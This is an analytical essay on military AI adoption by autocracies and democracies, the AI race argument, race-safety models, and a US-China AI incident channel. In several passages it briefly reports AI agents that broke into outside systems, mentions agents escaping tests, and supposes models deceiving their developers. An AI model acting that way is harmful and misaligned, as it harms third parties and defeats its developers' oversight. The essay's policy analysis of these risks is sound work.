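In July 2023 the PLA's equipment department asked the public for tips about corrupt purchases going back to October 2017. Li Shangfu had run the department for most of that time and was by then defence minister. He vanished from public view weeks later, and in June 2024 the Party expelled both him and his predecessor as minister. Xi also replaced the leaders of the Rocket Force, which controls China's land-based missiles. His wider campaign against corruption in the military has brought down two former vice-chairmen of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, and about a dozen generals, according to Tsuchiya in *Frontiers of Research on China's Military and Security*. In October 2025 the Party expelled a serving vice-chairman, He Weidong, and in January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of the other, Zhang Youxia.

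Evidence about the equipment itself is thinner. In January 2024 Bloomberg reported an American intelligence assessment that some Chinese missiles contained water instead of fuel and that some missile silos had faulty lids. The sources were unnamed American officials, and some analysts doubted the claim about water. The Pentagon's annual report on China that December concluded more cautiously that corruption may have disrupted the PLA's progress towards its 2027 goals.

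Such corruption matters for AI because planning software relies on what units report. If a plan needs 100 missiles to launch and brigades report that 90 per cent of theirs are ready, the software assigns 112. If only 60 per cent actually work, about 67 will launch, and a better algorithm would not fix this because it would use the same reports. Automatic sensors on each missile could help, as they did with air pollution, if the officers who maintain them have no reason to tamper with them.

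Xi may have removed some officers for disloyalty, so the purges are not a reliable measure of how bad the equipment is. The army's newspaper accused Zhang of undermining Xi's authority over the armed forces. But if the charges about procurement are even partly true, the leadership took almost six years to start investigating publicly. In February 2026 the PLA also banned an AI contractor, 100 Trust, from bidding for a year because it had submitted falsified documents. The private company had won some of the largest DeepSeek contracts.

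### Does military-civil fusion work?

Through military-civil fusion, China has tried to make its armed forces and civilian industry share technology, people and facilities. Many American officials assume that this gives the PLA quicker access to AI. Jeffrey Ding tested the assumption with a measure that covers four channels of sharing, and concluded that China "lags significantly behind the U.S." in the efficient use of common technologies, facilities and personnel. He reported the finding in ChinAI before the study's publication in Security Studies. He adds that the American armed forces probably lead the world in using private companies to adopt cloud computing.

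CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* gives a more favourable picture of China. State-owned companies still lead in AI-related defence contracts, but newer suppliers and universities without well-known military ties play a substantial part. Both findings can be true, since China could be improving quickly while remaining well behind. Also, Ding measures how efficiently a country shares resources in general, and a country that is inefficient overall can still rush a few favoured AI projects.

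Beijing now rarely uses the phrase "military-civil fusion" in public. *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2026) argues that officials dropped it because it had become a major irritant in relations with the United States, but continued the policy. Counting mentions of fusion in official documents would therefore understate the effort. Even so, Ding's result counts against a general authoritarian advantage, because fusion is the clearest case of an autocracy using its control over industry for military ends. The American lead is probably due in large part to a large private technology sector whose companies want government contracts.

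### Russia and Ukraine

Ukraine and Russia have had the strongest reason to adopt AI quickly. Ukraine reorganised first. In 2023 its government set up Brave1, a platform that connects soldiers with drone makers, and in June 2024 it launched a separate branch of the armed forces for unmanned systems. Russia announced a similar branch in December 2024, and an official said in November 2025 that it was operating.

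Few of Ukraine's drones used AI at first. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that about 10,000 of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine bought in 2024, or 0.5 per cent, were AI-enhanced. The software took over some of the pilot's tasks, but people still made the decision to attack. Numbers then grew quickly, and in July 2025 the company Auterion announced a Pentagon contract to send Ukraine 33,000 AI guidance kits by the end of the year. Russia was also using AI, and in 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian drone that could search for targets by itself. Outsiders cannot count Russia's AI-assisted drones well enough to say whether it was behind Ukraine, or by how much, and Ding cites evidence that people have exaggerated the role of AI in both sides' drones.

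Russia has been quicker with some other changes. It was the first to make large-scale use of drones guided through fibre-optic cable, which cannot be jammed. Its treatment of drone crews also shows both sides of Talmadge's argument. In September 2024 two well-known Russian drone operators died in an infantry assault after their commander had broken up their unit. They had recorded a video accusing him of lying to his superiors, and the defence minister ordered an inquiry. Around the same time, the ministry created Rubikon, a drone centre whose crews became some of Russia's most effective. Like Saddam in 1986, the Russian leadership gave a selected force freedom and resources that ordinary units lacked.

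Ukraine rewards honest reporting more directly. Units upload video of the targets they destroy, officials check it, and the units receive points to spend on drones they choose. This gives commanders better information and shows manufacturers which products work. An autocracy could copy the scheme, and Russia also pays soldiers for destroying equipment.

Russia and Ukraine make an imperfect test of regime type. Martial law has prevented national elections in Ukraine since 2022, and V-Dem has classed the country as an electoral autocracy for part of the war. Ukraine is still much more open than Russia, and its journalists expose corruption in military purchasing. Both armies adapted far faster than armies at peace, which suggests that war was the main cause of their speed.

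### The Pentagon's delays

The United States has the best AI models but buys weapons slowly. According to *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) by GAO, Congress's audit agency, an advanced weapon system takes about 12 years on average to deliver. The Pentagon has repeatedly tried to bypass its own buying process. In August 2023 it launched Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. By January 2025 the programme's future was uncertain (Robertson, 2025, *The Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ drone bonanza faces an uncertain future*). The Pentagon missed its goal that August, having delivered hundreds of systems rather than thousands.

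A separate effort, the Drone Dominance Program, makes companies compete in trials called Gauntlets. After the second Gauntlet, the Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 drones (Harper 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*). In 2024, Ukraine bought that many about every 11 days on average.

In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite the military's scattered drone efforts under a four-star officer. The plan, which Vincent (2026) obtained for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, calls for a nominated commander by 7 January 2027 and initial operations by 1 October. By then Ukraine's drone branch will be more than three years old. A new command needs authorisation from Congress, but the officials in charge wrote that Hegseth could delegate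 powers he already has if Congress does not pass legislation. As with the order to withdraw Anthropic's models, an American official may be able to move quickly by relying on existing powers.

Moving faster has weakened the Pentagon's own checks. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports the GAO's finding that staff cuts had let weapons reach troops with undocumented shortfalls in how well they work and survive attack. The office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). An American commander, like a Chinese one, could therefore be planning with wrong information about his own weapons. But in the American case, auditors outside the Pentagon found the problem and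 published it while Congress could still act.

AI planning tools help most when several armies can use them together, so American allies also have to agree on how to share them. CSET reported in September 2026 that the main barriers to joint use are political or bureaucratic. A dictator with few allies avoids these negotiations but has less allied data and fewer allied forces to draw on.

### Weeks or years?

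Anthropic's policy paper *2028* argues that when a new model becomes good at choosing targets, finding software flaws or coordinating swarms of drones, the regime that controls it can field that ability "in weeks, not years". It notes that the PLA is already buying DeepSeek models to coordinate unmanned vehicles. Its evidence for the timescale is a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where the cycle of developing and testing military technology has shrunk to weeks.

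Ding disagrees, based on his research into electricity, which like AI was a general-purpose technology. Electrification changed armed forces gradually over decades, mainly through communication, transport and logistics, more than through striking new weapons. He expects AI to follow a similar path, but accepts that it might not if AI speeds up its own development. A reader of his newsletter objected that he gives this possibility only a sentence, which is a fair criticism now that AI does a growing share of AI research.

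Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides are timing different stages of adoption. Suppose a new ability takes 24 months of software development, 12 months of equipment purchases and 24 months of training. If AI cuts software development to one month, the total falls from 60 months to 37. But an army that already has the drones and trained crews needs only the software, and can have the upgrade within weeks. Ukraine is in that position with many of its drones, after years of building up equipment and crews. Finding software flaws needs little equipment, so Anthropic's estimate is most plausible there. Ding's is more plausible for logistics and command, where thousands of people have to change how they work.

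AI could also shorten the other stages, for instance by designing equipment or training crews in simulators, though nobody knows by how much. But Anthropic's argument applies equally to elected governments, which could install a new model just as quickly if their armies had the equipment and crews, and the example Anthropic relies on comes from a country resisting an autocracy.

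## What does the evidence mean for the argument that democracies must race?

Anthropic's forecast that a regime could deploy new AI abilities within weeks is one premise of the race argument, which holds that democracies must not slow down. The argument already influences policy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, cite the risk of losing ground to competitors. Most of the argument's premises are about something other than speed.

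### Where the argument needs speed

People rarely set out the whole argument. A version that most of its defenders would probably accept has six premises:

1. Whoever first builds much more powerful AI will gain a decisive advantage over other states.
2. It would be far worse for an authoritarian state to hold that advantage than for a democracy to hold it.
3. The authoritarian rival will keep going whatever the democracies do.
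4. The rival is close enough and fast enough to overtake the democracies if they slow down. (Only this premise needs a claim about the rival's speed.)
5. No agreement can reliably get both sides to slow down.
6. Being overtaken is more dangerous than the accidents that haste would cause.

The argument needs only one strong rival close behind, whatever made that rival strong. China could be that rival because it has many engineers and plenty of electricity, even if censorship and fear of the state hold it back. Evidence against a general authoritarian speed advantage therefore does not refute the argument, but it does affect how long democracies could slow down without losing their lead.

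Suppose the leader is L months ahead and slows to a fraction f of its normal pace, while the rival advances at r times the leader's normal pace. The rival draws level after

L ÷ (r − f) months

With a lead of six months and a leader that slows to half its normal pace, the results are:

| Rival's pace, compared with the leader's normal pace | Months until it draws level |
|---|---|
| A quarter faster (1.25) | 8 |
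| The same (1) | 12 |
| A quarter slower (0.75) | 24 |
| Half (0.5) | Never |

Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have stayed close to American ones by getting around export controls and by training their models on the outputs of American models. If that is right, a slowdown by American laboratories would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have less to copy, and overtaking would be much harder than following a few months behind. Anthropic's account therefore weakens the case that China would quickly pull ahead.

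### From a healthy lead to a slower pace

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the argument famous in June 2024 with his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He cited the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could be equally decisive. He dismissed a safety treaty as fanciful because either side could gain so much by breaking it. He wrote that the main hope was for democracies to keep a healthy lead, closer to two years than two months, and spend part of it on safety.

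Some of his predictions have not held up. He expected electricity rather than chips to limit the largest data centres, and thought China could win by building more of them. By late 2026 China had the electricity but was short of good chips. His one argument that autocracy itself could bring speed was that China could move faster through the period when AI improves itself if it were willing to take less care than the United States. But any government can gain speed by taking less care, and doing so raises the risk of disaster.

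In a 2025 interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said it was "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down. He suggested using export controls to build a lead of perhaps two years and spending six months of it on safety, though he admitted that this might not work. Anthropic's *2028* paper of May 2026 kept the idea and set a target of a 12- to 24-month lead. It argued that if Chinese laboratories were level or close behind, companies in both countries would release models with less testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate. The company also conceded that the word "race" can mislead, because there may be no point at which one side has won for good.

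In September 2026 Amodei called for slowing down. AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, he wrote, because it was increasingly building its own successors, and the OpenAI agents that attacked outside systems had shown what a more capable group might do. He proposed three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators access like that of its own employees.
- Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
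- Democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify that those governments comply.

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. He also hopes to gain "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities. But estimates of the American lead in late 2026 ran from three to nine months, so democracies could not gain a year on their own without slowing down by more than their lead. They would need a longer lead or China's agreement.

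Amodei accepts most of the race argument but not its conclusion. He fears a Chinese lead, but thinks democracies should use whatever margin they have to be careful. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the machines that make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese firms' remote use of foreign data centres. In November he again rejected a pause, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

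### Ding's and Bauschard's objections

Jeffrey Ding disputes Anthropic's deadline. He points out in ChinAI that in January 2025 Amodei expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and that Anthropic's paper has moved the date to 2028. If AI takes ten years or more to change the balance of power, the drawbacks of chip controls matter more, because the controls give China a motive to build an independent chip industry and it would have time to do so. The rapid progress of 2026 has made Anthropic's dates harder to dismiss, at least for model capabilities.

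He also rejects the idea that the world must be led by either democratic or authoritarian AI. People once expected the internet to spread democracy, and he thinks it is just as simplistic to expect Chinese AI to spread dictatorship. Products from the two countries also mix, as when the American company Perplexity let its subscribers use a model from China's Moonshot AI. The evidence on surveillance exports supports part of his objection, because both countries sold surveillance systems and China's went mostly to governments that wanted them. But the worry that better AI would strengthen repression inside China remains.

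Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on education and AI, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he objects that Amodei does not define a "lead", since a country can be ahead on models and behind on adoption. Bauschard argues that a lead matters militarily only if it lasts and lets one side do something the other cannot counter, such as disabling the other's weapons through cyberattacks. The available evidence makes this objection hard to answer, because a gap of several months in test scores does not show what either military could do.

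He also sees a contradiction, because Amodei warns that AI may escape human control but assumes that China's AI will obey the state that built it. The contradiction is only partial. Amodei thinks Chinese projects would be more likely to lose control of AI, but that if they kept control, they could dominate democracies with weapons such as AI-driven drones. But the agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 belonged to American companies, so those companies' greater caution has not removed the danger.

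Bauschard's most serious warning is that a large lead could cause a war. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, which warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AI that matches people at almost any task, it might move against Taiwan or sabotage the American effort before the advantage became permanent. The healthy lead Aschenbrenner describes would give the United States time to be careful, but it could also convince China that it had to act soon.

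### Beijing's reply

China's commerce ministry responded to Amodei's September essay within two days, calling it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", Stan reports. The state-run Global Times quoted three Chinese researchers who argued that Amodei wanted both cooperation and containment. One of them, Xiang Ligang, pointed out that Amodei accepts that slowing AI would eventually require China's cooperation, yet wants to restrict its chips and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

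The researchers have their own reasons to oppose chip controls, but they describe the plan fairly. An equal slowdown by both sides would leave China behind, and continued controls would leave it further behind. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, thinks China will not accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. He recommends that the United States use the threat of throttling China's progress to get a deal in which both countries slow down. Salib would therefore treat chip controls as something to bargain with, whereas Amodei wants to keep them while the two countries talk.

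Other researchers think the United States could slow down without a deal. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the country has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and argues that this matters more than a few months' lead in research. As AI does more of the research, adding chips becomes like adding researchers. The extra chips can also run more AI workers in the economy and, if necessary, the armed forces.

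Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute when the United States could not. This comes close to a real authoritarian speed advantage, because the Party can order companies to share and an American president would find that much harder. But the United States has nine times as much compute as China, so a pooled Chinese project would have more than the largest American company only if that company held less than a ninth of the American total, about 11 per cent. If four companies split the American total equally, each would have more than twice as much as all of China. Pooling would also be difficult, since much of China's spare capacity consists of incompatible chips in scattered data centres.

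### Would the rival race anyway?

Defenders of racing often treat the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects this view, arguing that racing raises the risk of catastrophe and makes the opponent more likely to race too.

Some made-up payoffs show how much depends on the risk. A country gets 3 if both are careful, 4 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 1 if only the rival races. Racing is then always better, by 4 to 3 against a careful rival and by 2 to 1 against a racing one. Now suppose that any race carries a 60 per cent chance of a disaster that leaves both countries with nothing:

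| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country is careful | 3 | 0.4 |
| Country races | 1.6 | 0.8 |

Each side is now better off being careful if it expects its rival to be careful, but still better off racing if it expects its rival to race. A false belief that the rival will never slow down can therefore start a race that neither side wants.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar result with a more realistic model. Two firms choose their speed at every moment, and the danger rises as AI gets further ahead of safety research. When the danger is low, both firms race. At intermediate levels, either racing or slowing down can be stable. Faster safety research, a greater danger and more patient firms all favour slowing down. The paper concerns firms, but two governments that feared the same disaster would face much the same choice.

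### How a lead becomes safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

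A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is the first team's enmity towards the other. The first team does not mind who wins if e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by making up the difference with fewer precautions, so its own safety must be just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s, the chance that the leader's AI works multiplied by what that outcome is worth to the loser. The second team gains nothing by cutting corners when

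s − Δ = (1 − e)s

which simplifies to

s = Δ ÷ e

The leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus that level. Taking more precautions would let the second team win by cutting corners, while taking fewer would add unnecessary risk.

The lead and the precautions are measured in the same units, so a lead of 1 equals the most a team could gain by dropping every precaution. If full precautions took a year, a lead of 0.6 would be about seven months.

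In this model, when enmity is at its highest, the leader spends exactly its lead on safety, as in Amodei's rule that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. If enmity were 0.5, the leader could spend twice its lead, because the second team would rather see a careful rival succeed than win recklessly. The model therefore implies that better relations with China would make it safer to slow down, even if the gap stayed the same.

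### The cost of misjudging a rival

With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.6, the leader's safety level is 0.6 and the risk of disaster is 40 per cent. If both teams act as if the lead were only 0.2, perhaps because they assume that an authoritarian state is moving faster than it is, the leader cuts its safety level to 0.2. The risk then doubles to 80 per cent, although the actual lead is still 0.6. The same happens if only the leader is mistaken, because a rival that took no precautions would still score 0.4 below the leader.

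Underestimating a rival is dangerous too. If the leader thinks its lead is 0.9 when it is really 0.6, it chooses a safety level of 0.9. A rival that knows the real lead can then win with a safety level just under 0.3.

| Lead, as the leader sees it (true lead 0.6) | Leader's safety level | Winner | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | Leader | 40% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | Leader | 80% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | Rival | Just over 70% |

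The model therefore gives democracies a reason to estimate China's speed accurately, and to check claims that China is fast as well as the comforting claim that autocracy makes it slow.

Governments have overrated rivals before. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) describes how Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959. When the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Khrushchev had hoped the boast would make the Americans back down, but it encouraged them to build more missiles, and by 1965 they had more than 1,000.

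The United States could overestimate China's AI capabilities, as it overestimated the Soviet missile force in the late 1950s. Beijing publishes ambitious adoption targets, local officials announce data centres that later stand idle, and American companies seeking chip controls or government contracts have reasons to stress the Chinese threat. An autocracy's false figures can mislead foreign governments as well as its own rulers. Satellite photographs helped correct the missile estimates because analysts could count launch sites. Outsiders can similarly estimate a country's chips and electricity, but not what its best unreleased model can do.

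### Does more information make a race safer?

Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing more can increase the danger. They compared three cases, in which teams know nobody's capabilities (not even their own), know only their own, or know everyone's. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, and a higher maximum means that skill matters more compared with skipping precautions. For two teams, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

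| Enmity | Maximum capability | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The race is safest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, because a team that doesn't know where it stands has little reason to take risks. When teams know only their own capability, weak ones take the most risks, so the danger is greatest when both are weak. When everyone's capability is public, the danger comes from teams being closely matched. Secrecy between rivals is therefore safer than openness in the first row of the table and more dangerous in the second.

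More teams usually increase the risk. In the first row, having five teams instead of two would raise it from 42 to 67 per cent when capabilities are public. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, because the winner among many teams is unlikely to be weak. Ding quotes this exception to question whether a large American lead is safer. But the exception concerns the number of teams, not the size of the lead, and when capabilities are public, a longer lead always makes the leader more careful in this model.

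Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck. In the original model the team with the higher score always wins. In theirs, the chance that team 1 beats team 2 is

e^(mk₁) ÷ (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

The variable m measures how strongly a team's score determines whether it wins the race. A team whose score is 0.2 higher wins 60 per cent of the time if m is 2 and 98 per cent of the time if m is 20. When m is low, luck matters more and skipping precautions gains little, so both sides are more careful and public information is safer than secrecy. In an example with an enmity of 0.9, secrecy became the safer option only when m rose above about 6.

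It is unclear which case fits AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be more decisive when a new technology improves on an existing one and everyone knows what it takes to succeed. AI partly fits this description because models have improved predictably with more compute. But progress also depends on new ideas, and nobody can predict who will have them.

A race that unfolds over time adds a reason to prefer openness, because a country can match its rival's restraint only if it can see that restraint. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance, and reports that slowing down is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that racing is likely to encourage secrecy, which also makes public debate about the risks harder. It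 warns that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed worse.

### When the slower rival is more dangerous

Evidence that China is slower than people fear does not show that it is safe. A state that hides its failures is harder to check and may repeat mistakes that others could have helped it avoid. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations by 2025, and that none had published tests of whether their models could help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The laboratories may have run tests they did not publish, but outsiders cannot rely on them.

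The basic race model misses this danger, because only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues changed that by letting both teams run risky tests. If the winner contributes a share g of overall safety, then

overall safety = g × winner's safety + (1 − g) × loser's safety

Suppose the winner's safety level is 0.6, the loser takes no precautions, and g is 0.8. Overall safety is then 0.48, so the risk rises from 40 to 52 per cent. Beyond this direct effect, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's mistakes matter more, because neither side gets the full benefit of its own care.

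A trailing country's behavior probably depends on how hostile the rivalry is. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a trailing country does not use a risky technology until it catches up if the rivalry is moderately adversarial or the country is not very capable. This result does not extend to highly adversarial rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a related finding that a larger gap makes a race safer when enmity is low but more dangerous when it is high. If that is right, a 24-month American lead could make American laboratories more careful and Chinese ones more reckless.

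The danger from a careless rival is also a weak reason to go faster. Even if the United States reached an ability a year before China, a Chinese laboratory could still lose control of its own model when it caught up. A lead would help if the leader used the time to build defences or to persuade its rival to be careful. Anthropic thinks safety talks are most likely to succeed when the American lead is large. Nuclear history gives this view only mixed support. In 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, it proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union refused. The two countries signed their first limits on long-range missiles in 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up.

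If democracies overrate an authoritarian rival's speed, they need better estimates of what it can do. If the rival hides its accidents, they need ways to learn about them without relying on its honesty. A government has reason to work on both at once.

### The US–China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China started to build a small arrangement of this kind. On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the talks left out chip controls. Later that week Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to set up the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Phoenix adds that they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another round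 in November. But Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI.

*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent described a broader agenda. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. He also wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems, and this is how it could do most to correct exaggerated fears. If American officials saw how Chinese laboratories tested their models, they would have better evidence of China's abilities than announcements and leaderboards provide. In a very decisive race, though, learning that the rival was close could make both sides take less care over safety. Sharing safety methods avoids most of this problem, because better tests help both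 sides without revealing who is ahead.

Incident alerts are more awkward to share. A warning that an agent has broken out of a test also reveals that its developer has an agent able to do so, and perhaps a flaw that others could exploit. Both governments therefore have reasons to send warnings late or leave out details. Neither can report incidents that companies or local officials withhold from it, as officials in Wuhan withheld information about early covid cases.

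The nuclear accident at Chernobyl shows that a warning system needs a way for other countries to detect the danger, as well as a telephone line. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government told the world on 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. That September, governments including the Soviet one adopted a convention that requires states to warn others quickly about nuclear accidents that could affect them. The convention works better because radiation crosses borders and instruments in other countries can detect it. An AI agent that attacks foreign computers also leaves traces abroad, but a model that deceives its developers inside a laboratory does not.

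By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Without a threshold, officials could decide that almost any embarrassing incident was too minor to report. A rule requiring an alert whenever an AI agent entered a foreign system without permission would be easier to check, because the victim could tell its own government.

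Several American organisations want the dialogue to go further. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged both countries to discuss loss of control and how to moderate the speed of AI development. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends using the talks to prepare ways of verifying any limits. Power use and chip shipments could reveal large training centres, much as satellites revealed missile sites, but they would not show what the chips were computing. Ding points out that chips could help to verify an agreement, and that tighter chip controls would make China less likely to cooperate. If the controls pushed Chinese laboratories to use domestic chips, American chipmakers could not build verification features into those chips.

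The race argument assumes that the democracy would like to slow down and the autocracy refuses, but the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November did not fit that pattern. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI. Xi's words are weak evidence that China would accept binding limits, because the country that is behind has more to gain from asking the one ahead to slow down, and China has not published a limit of its own. They do count against the assumption that Beijing would refuse to talk.

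Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That goes further than the understanding Xi reached with President Biden in November 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither side can easily check whether the other complies, because the records look much the same whether an officer weighs each decision or approves every target the software suggests. The chip dispute also continued. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American curbs on AI chips among the first tests of the two leaders' goodwill.
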